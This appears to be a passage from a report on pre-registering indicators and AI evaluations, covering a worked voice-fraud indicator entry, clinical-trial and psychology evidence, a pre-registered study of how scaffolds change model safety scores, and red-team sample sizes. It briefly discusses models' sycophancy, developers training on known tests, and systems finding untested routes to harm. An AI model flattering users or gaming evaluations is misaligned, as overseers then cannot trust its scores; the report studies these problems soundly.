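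Different organizations can use the same estimate with different thresholds. Abraham and colleagues call for triggers that weigh false positives against false negatives separately for groups such as regulators and civil-society responders. A charity loses little by warning people about cloned voices, so a 5 percent chance of danger may be enough for it to act. A regulator that wrongly banned voice-cloning tools would seriously harm legitimate users, so it could reasonably require a much higher probability.

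## Pre-registration: fixing the indicators before the data arrive

Pre-registration means publishing a dated record, before seeing the data, of what will be measured and how it will be judged. The record makes it visible if people later switch to other measures of success, as Connecticut officials did when road deaths stopped falling in the summer of 1956.

Shrinkage and comparison series correct an indicator after a committee has chosen it. Both need records that the committee may not have kept, such as past readings of the measures it did not choose. Writing a plan in advance creates those records.

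### What a plan records

A plan for a set of indicators lists every candidate the committee considered, including the rejected ones, and gives a reason for each choice. Readers should expect regression toward the mean in a measure chosen because it rose most last quarter, but less so in one chosen because the harm it tracks ruins people financially. The plan also sets rules for adding, replacing and retiring measures.

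Each chosen measure then needs its own specific entry, because a benchmark's name alone doesn't show exactly what was measured. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) trace a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" to accuracy on the advanced questions in one version of the test, MATH-500.

The entry below is for the invented committee's measure of voice fraud, which jumped from 85 cases in the second quarter of 2026 to 115 in the third. About 2.5 million people use the tools.

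| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registered | December 15, 2026, version 1.0, in a public registry |
| Question | Has voice fraud become more common per user of voice-cloning tools? |
| Candidates considered | All forty measures on the committee's list, with their past readings attached |
| Reason for choice | Victims lose large sums and rarely recover them. The committee also noticed this measure because it had just risen. |
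| Source and version | National police fraud file, coding manual 2.1, with cases dated by when the fraud happened |
| What counts | One case per victim who lost money, if an investigator judged a cloned voice probable or certain |
| Exposure | Average monthly users of the five largest voice-cloning tools, from audited company returns |
| Formula | Cases in the quarter ÷ users in millions |
| Baseline | 40 per million, the average for April 2024 to March 2026 |
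| Quarters left out | April to December 2026, because the committee chose the measure using some of these data and has seen early reports for the rest |
| Period for judging | January to December 2027 |
| Reading dates | 90 days after each quarter ends. The committee publishes every reading. |
| Threshold for a rise or fall | A 2027 average of at least 45 or at most 35 per million |
| Threshold for a quick review | Any quarter above 50. Investigators check the cases within two weeks, but the committee does not announce a trend. |
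| Missing or changed data | If a company stops reporting users, publish the count without a rate. If the police change their manual, count both ways for two quarters. |
| Replacement | Only if the police file closes, with four quarters of overlap if possible |
| Retirement | After eight quarters in a row below 5 per million, and never because of one low reading |

The thresholds come from the noise in earlier readings. Suppose one quarter's rate has a standard deviation of 4 per million. The eight-quarter baseline then has a standard error of 1.4 and the 2027 average has one of 2, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(1.4² + 2²), or about 2.4. A rise of 5 is about two standard errors, so if the underlying rate stays the same, the committee will wrongly announce a rise about 2 percent of the time.

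The same figures give the committee a 98 percent chance of detecting a rise in the real rate to 50, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a rise to 44. Publishing the lower chance in advance makes it harder to present a failure to detect a rise as proof that the rate didn't rise.

The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of candidate measures. If the committee applied the same standard to forty independent measures, it would have a 57 percent chance of announcing at least one false rise in a year. To reduce that to 5 percent, it would have to raise the threshold for voice fraud from 45 to about 47.4. Readers can check this adjustment only if they know how many measures the committee was watching.

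### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the result meant to decide whether the treatment works. Of the 25 published later, two (8 percent) did. All the later trials had registered with the public database ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier trials had.

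Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers could have picked the main outcome afterward, their success rate might have come close to the old 57 percent.

Picking the best of many outcomes is the same error as picking the largest of forty rises. A treatment with no effect has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a significant benefit on any one measure. With 26 independent measures, the chance that at least one shows a benefit is 48 percent. The same share of the later trials found a benefit, though some of those twelve benefits may be real.

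Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Because all of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, their data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Routine heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Tougher comparisons are a less likely explanation, because the share of trials using a placebo barely changed, from 60 to 64 percent.

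The timing of registration is another weakness. Twelve of the later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so some may have registered after they began collecting data. Ten of the 25 later trials came from four grants, although counting each grant once still leaves only two successes in 19.

### Registered reports in psychology

In psychology, researchers can compare registered studies with ordinary ones from the same period. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data and promises to publish the paper whatever the result. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval, though researchers may add exploratory analyses.

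*Preregistration in practice* summarizes three comparisons of pre-registered and ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 44 percent of registered reports and 96 percent of ordinary papers. The gaps were smaller in the other two comparisons, which also included studies whose authors had registered a plan without any promise of publication. Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64 percent of pre-registered papers and 79 percent of others, and Toth and colleagues found them in 48 percent and 66 percent. The median effect in Schäfer and Schwarz's data was 0.16 in pre-registered papers and 0.36 in others.

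The promise to publish probably explains part of the larger gap. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98 percent of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48 percent of negative ones. A dashboard gets similar protection if its managers publish every reading on schedule, including the unremarkable ones.

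None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to register their studies. People may register when they are testing an idea that is likely to fail, which would lower the success rate even if registration did nothing. *Registered reports* helps with this objection because it analyzes early experiments on extrasensory perception and on moving objects with the mind, where registered and unregistered papers tested similarly unlikely claims. Registered papers reported significant results in 11 of 131 tests (8.4 percent), compared with 66 of 232 (28.4 percent) for unregistered papers.

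If nobody has these powers, about 5 percent of tests should be significant by chance. That rate is within the margin of error for the registered papers (4.0 to 16.8 percent) and far below the rate for the others. The researchers who registered may already have been more careful, which could explain part of the gap.

### A pre-registered test of AI safety scores

Gringras (2026) applied these methods to AI in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, testing whether safety scores change when developers put a model inside a scaffold. A scaffold is software that splits up tasks, gives the model tools or has it review its own work. Gringras registered the hypotheses, benchmarks and scoring rules on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, and analyzed 60,112 scored evaluations of six models as they stood in February 2026.

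The models answered questions directly and through three scaffolds. On average, 75.9 percent of direct answers were safe. The figure was 75.1 percent with ReAct, a loop of reasoning and simple tools, and 75.0 percent with a critic that reviewed the first answer. It fell to 68.6 percent with map-reduce, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers.

Gringras declared in advance that a difference of less than 2 points would not matter in practice. The small drops with ReAct and the critic were statistically significant, so a researcher without that commitment could have reported that all three scaffolds make models less safe.

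The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. The critic lowered scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, by about 7.6 points and raised them on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by about 4.1. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at only 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. A plan should therefore list each benchmark separately instead of using one overall index.

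#### The format of the question

Map-reduce usually removed the multiple-choice options before passing on parts of a question, so its lower scores might have come from the change in format. When Gringras put the options back, four of the five models tested recovered 40 to 91 percent of their lost points, and Llama 4 recovered none. To measure the effect of format separately, Gringras also asked five models the same 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

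| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, scores differed by about 5 to 20 points between the multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The models' behavior may have differed less than that, because a program checked the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras fixed the design of this experiment before collecting its data but did not register it. Some samples were small, with only ten questions on AI facts.

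The format also changed which model came first. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 57.1 to 42.1 percent on multiple-choice questions, but Opus led 75.0 to 60.0 percent on open-ended ones. A committee that switched formats between readings could report a 33-point improvement in Opus without any change in the model.

#### The scoring rule

The registered plan was to use an AI judge to decide whether a model had refused a request. An earlier version of the paper used a keyword rule instead. The two methods agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35.

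The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings. Intermediate steps leaked information in 39.3 percent of cases under the keyword rule, but in 4.4 percent under the judge. DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests changed by 14.2 points under the keyword rule and by 3.6 points in the opposite direction under the judge. Only the reduction in needless refusals from map-reduce was similar under both, at 15.3 and 13.7 points respectively.

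The paper departed from its registered plan, but anyone could check the paper against the dated registration, and Gringras returned to the registered method.

#### Questions that didn't measure sycophancy

The plan also mistakenly listed 500 factual questions about AI as a test of sycophancy. One asked whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. Gringras replaced the questions after they had already been used in early data collection. An addendum to the registration added 500 questions in which a user expresses an opinion and the model has to resist agreeing. Gringras kept the old questions as a control with no safety content.

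The correction changed the results. No scaffold significantly lowered any model's score on the old questions, but on the new ones map-reduce lowered Opus's resistance to sycophancy by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. If Gringras had kept the original label, the study would have wrongly suggested that scaffolds do little harm to resistance to sycophancy.

A pre-registered plan can commit a committee to the wrong measure. Reading a sample of the questions or incident reports before registering takes little effort and helps guard against this. An addendum written after some data have arrived gives less protection than the original plan, but it still shows what changed and when.

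#### Other departures from the plan

Because Gringras registered a prediction for each of the four benchmarks, readers can see which ones failed. The data confirmed only one, that a critic would reduce sycophancy. Gringras had predicted no effect on TruthfulQA, but map-reduce lowered accuracy there by 19.3 points.

The paper lists nine departures from the plan, four of which Gringras later corrected. The other five include an added model, a different statistical method and a configuration error that halved the maximum length of scaffolded answers. A follow-up study with its own registration departed further from its plan, which called for new questions. All 600 questions had already appeared in the main study, and Gringras did not run the registered tests. The paper presents the follow-up results as descriptive only.

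Pre-registration cannot prevent some problems. In a side test, the scoring code counted the pronoun "I" as an answer letter, which created a 48-point gap between two agent frameworks. The gap shrank to 15 points after Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Opus, the drop from map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the small drops from the other scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. An independent team would need to repeat the study to rule out subtler advantages for Opus.

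### Does anyone do this for AI indicators?

Reuel and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how common pre-registration is. Their Evaluation Cards combine details about benchmarks, test runs and models in one public record covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The record has a field for a link to a pre-registered plan, but it is empty for every benchmark.

This doesn't prove that nobody registers, since Gringras did, and laboratories may have internal plans. The record also relies on leaderboards and other published sources that may leave out links to registrations. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, those sources also omit at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Evaluation Cards show readers what is missing but leave commitments made before a test to separate registries. PREP-Eval, a protocol designed for such commitments,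 was still under review when Reuel and colleagues cited it.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) report in *Reproducibility* that AI research venues don't require pre-registration. They want venues to require it so that policymakers can distinguish predictions from explanations invented afterward. NeurIPS held workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions compared with the main conference.

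Developers' safety frameworks come closer to pre-registration. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind planned to test models on tasks that stand in for dangerous abilities and to take precautions if a model succeeded. Setting a trigger before the test is one part of pre-registration. A full plan would also list the candidate tests and explain why the developer chose some and rejected others. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, with outside experts reviewing them.

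#### Deciding in advance what a clean test can show

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) proposes pre-registering red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. The registered plan would state the categories of harm, the lowest rate of harm the test should detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria. Testers can then check whether the test is large enough to detect that rate before they run it.

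If a model produces harmful output at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Getting that chance below 5 percent takes 299 attempts if the rate is 1 percent, and 2,995 if it is 0.1 percent. AdvBench, a common benchmark with 520 prompts, is large enough for a 1 percent rate, but a model with a 0.1 percent rate would give no harmful answers on it 59 percent of the time.

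A regulator can also set the size of the test from the cost of mistakes. Suppose it considers two rates equally likely at first, p and half of p, and judges that releasing a model with the higher rate would be 100 times as costly as delaying one with the lower. A clean result then has to be at most 1/100 as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one:

n ≥ ln(1/100) / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]

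This gives 915 clean attempts when p is 1 percent, 9,204 when it is 0.1 percent and 92,097 when it is 0.01 percent. Kaur concludes that no affordable set of prompts is large enough for the rarest and worst harms, and that developers should say so and rely on other evidence.

The plan also has to define what counts as one attempt. If an expert tries a hundred prompts and adapts each to the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Anthropic's Claude 2 model card leaves this unclear. It reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful.

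### Registering a measure at its peak

A committee can follow its plan and still mistake regression toward the mean for success. Suppose it had registered voice fraud with the latest reading as its baseline, which was 115 cases among 2.5 million users, or 46 per million. If the real rate never changed, the 2027 average would be about 40 per million, and the committee would report a 13 percent fall. The plan would make the mistake look more credible, because the committee had named the measure and the baseline in advance.

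This is why the worked entry leaves out the quarters that prompted the choice and uses only 2027 data to evaluate the measure. That year is the confirmation window, a period whose data played no part in choosing the indicator. The baseline must also predate the peak. When no earlier data exist, as with the first count of job cuts attributed to AI, the committee can use the first year after registration as the baseline and wait until the second year to report a trend.

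If a benchmark always uses the same tasks, waiting before the confirmation test isn't enough, so the plan should also specify new tasks for it. Gringras's follow-up plan required new tasks, but this was one of the requirements the study didn't meet.

### New risks and saturated tests

A fixed list can miss the danger that matters most. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers may not think of every way an AI system could cause harm, and that a system might find a way to do so that doesn't depend on the abilities they tested. Incident records can also change quickly. A list fixed in 2023 might not have included chatbots and self-harm, which had few entries in the OECD monitor until 2025.

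The best reply is to keep a separate exploratory list. The committee can add any measure to it at any time, including one that has just jumped, and can investigate it or warn the public immediately. For each measure, the committee records the date and the reading that attracted attention. A measure moves to the main list only at a scheduled review, for a reason such as the severity of the harm, and its confirmation window starts then.

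Old tests cause the opposite problem. Many benchmarks are already saturated, and a plan that kept them would show little change even as abilities grew. A rule for retiring saturated tests can prevent this. Because a single high score may be luck, the committee could, for example, wait until two successive models score above 95 percent, then run the old test alongside its replacement for at least one more model.

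Amendments allow for changes nobody foresaw. Each one needs a number, a date, a reason and a statement of whether anyone had already seen the data it affects. The original plan should stay public, so that readers can calculate the result under both versions. Readers should treat a result as exploratory if it depends on an amendment made after the data arrived.

### Targets that developers can train toward

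Pre-registration can make Goodhart's law a bigger problem, because developers learn early which tests will count, know that those tests won't change, and can then train on them.

Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold back some test questions and control access to them. The plan can still state the subject, the number of questions, the format and the scoring rule. It can also include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of hidden questions. When the testers release the file, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the testers didn't swap the file after seeing the results.

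Using a public and a hidden question set together can also help detect training on the public questions. If scores on the public questions rise from 60 to 90 percent while scores on equally difficult hidden ones rise only to 70, such training is a likely reason. Hidden questions become less useful with repeated use, though, because developers learn from each score they receive. Outsiders also can't inspect them, so a mislabeled set like Gringras's original sycophancy items could go unnoticed for longer. An outside reviewer with access to the hidden questions could reduce that risk.

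Incident rates need different protection. A company can't train a model on next year's police reports, but it could lower its reported fraud rate by counting inactive accounts as users. The worked entry therefore specifies audited figures.

### Plans that nobody follows

Trial registration spread slowly in medicine. Many major journals began to require it in the early 2000s, according to Kaplan and Irvin, but *Registration of published randomized trials*, which combined 19 studies covering 5,144 trials, estimated that only 25 percent of published trials were registered in 2005 and 52 percent in 2015.

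An organization could also register several plans and publicize only the one that gives the answer it wants. A single public registry makes this easier to detect, if someone checks. With registered reports, an editor compares the finished paper with the plan. A dashboard's publisher could give that job to an outside reviewer, who would publish a short list of departures from the plan with each year's results. Funders or regulators could refuse to rely on results published without this list.

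Researchers in a survey cited by Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams said that pre-registration added stress and made projects longer, although they recommended it overall. Pre-registration doesn't seem to make research less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated registered reports higher for rigor than ordinary papers on similar topics, and no lower for novelty or creativity.

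For a committee with forty indicators, most of the work comes in the first year, when it has to define each measure and collect its past readings. The committee could start with the few indicators that trigger expensive decisions and keep the rest on the exploratory list.
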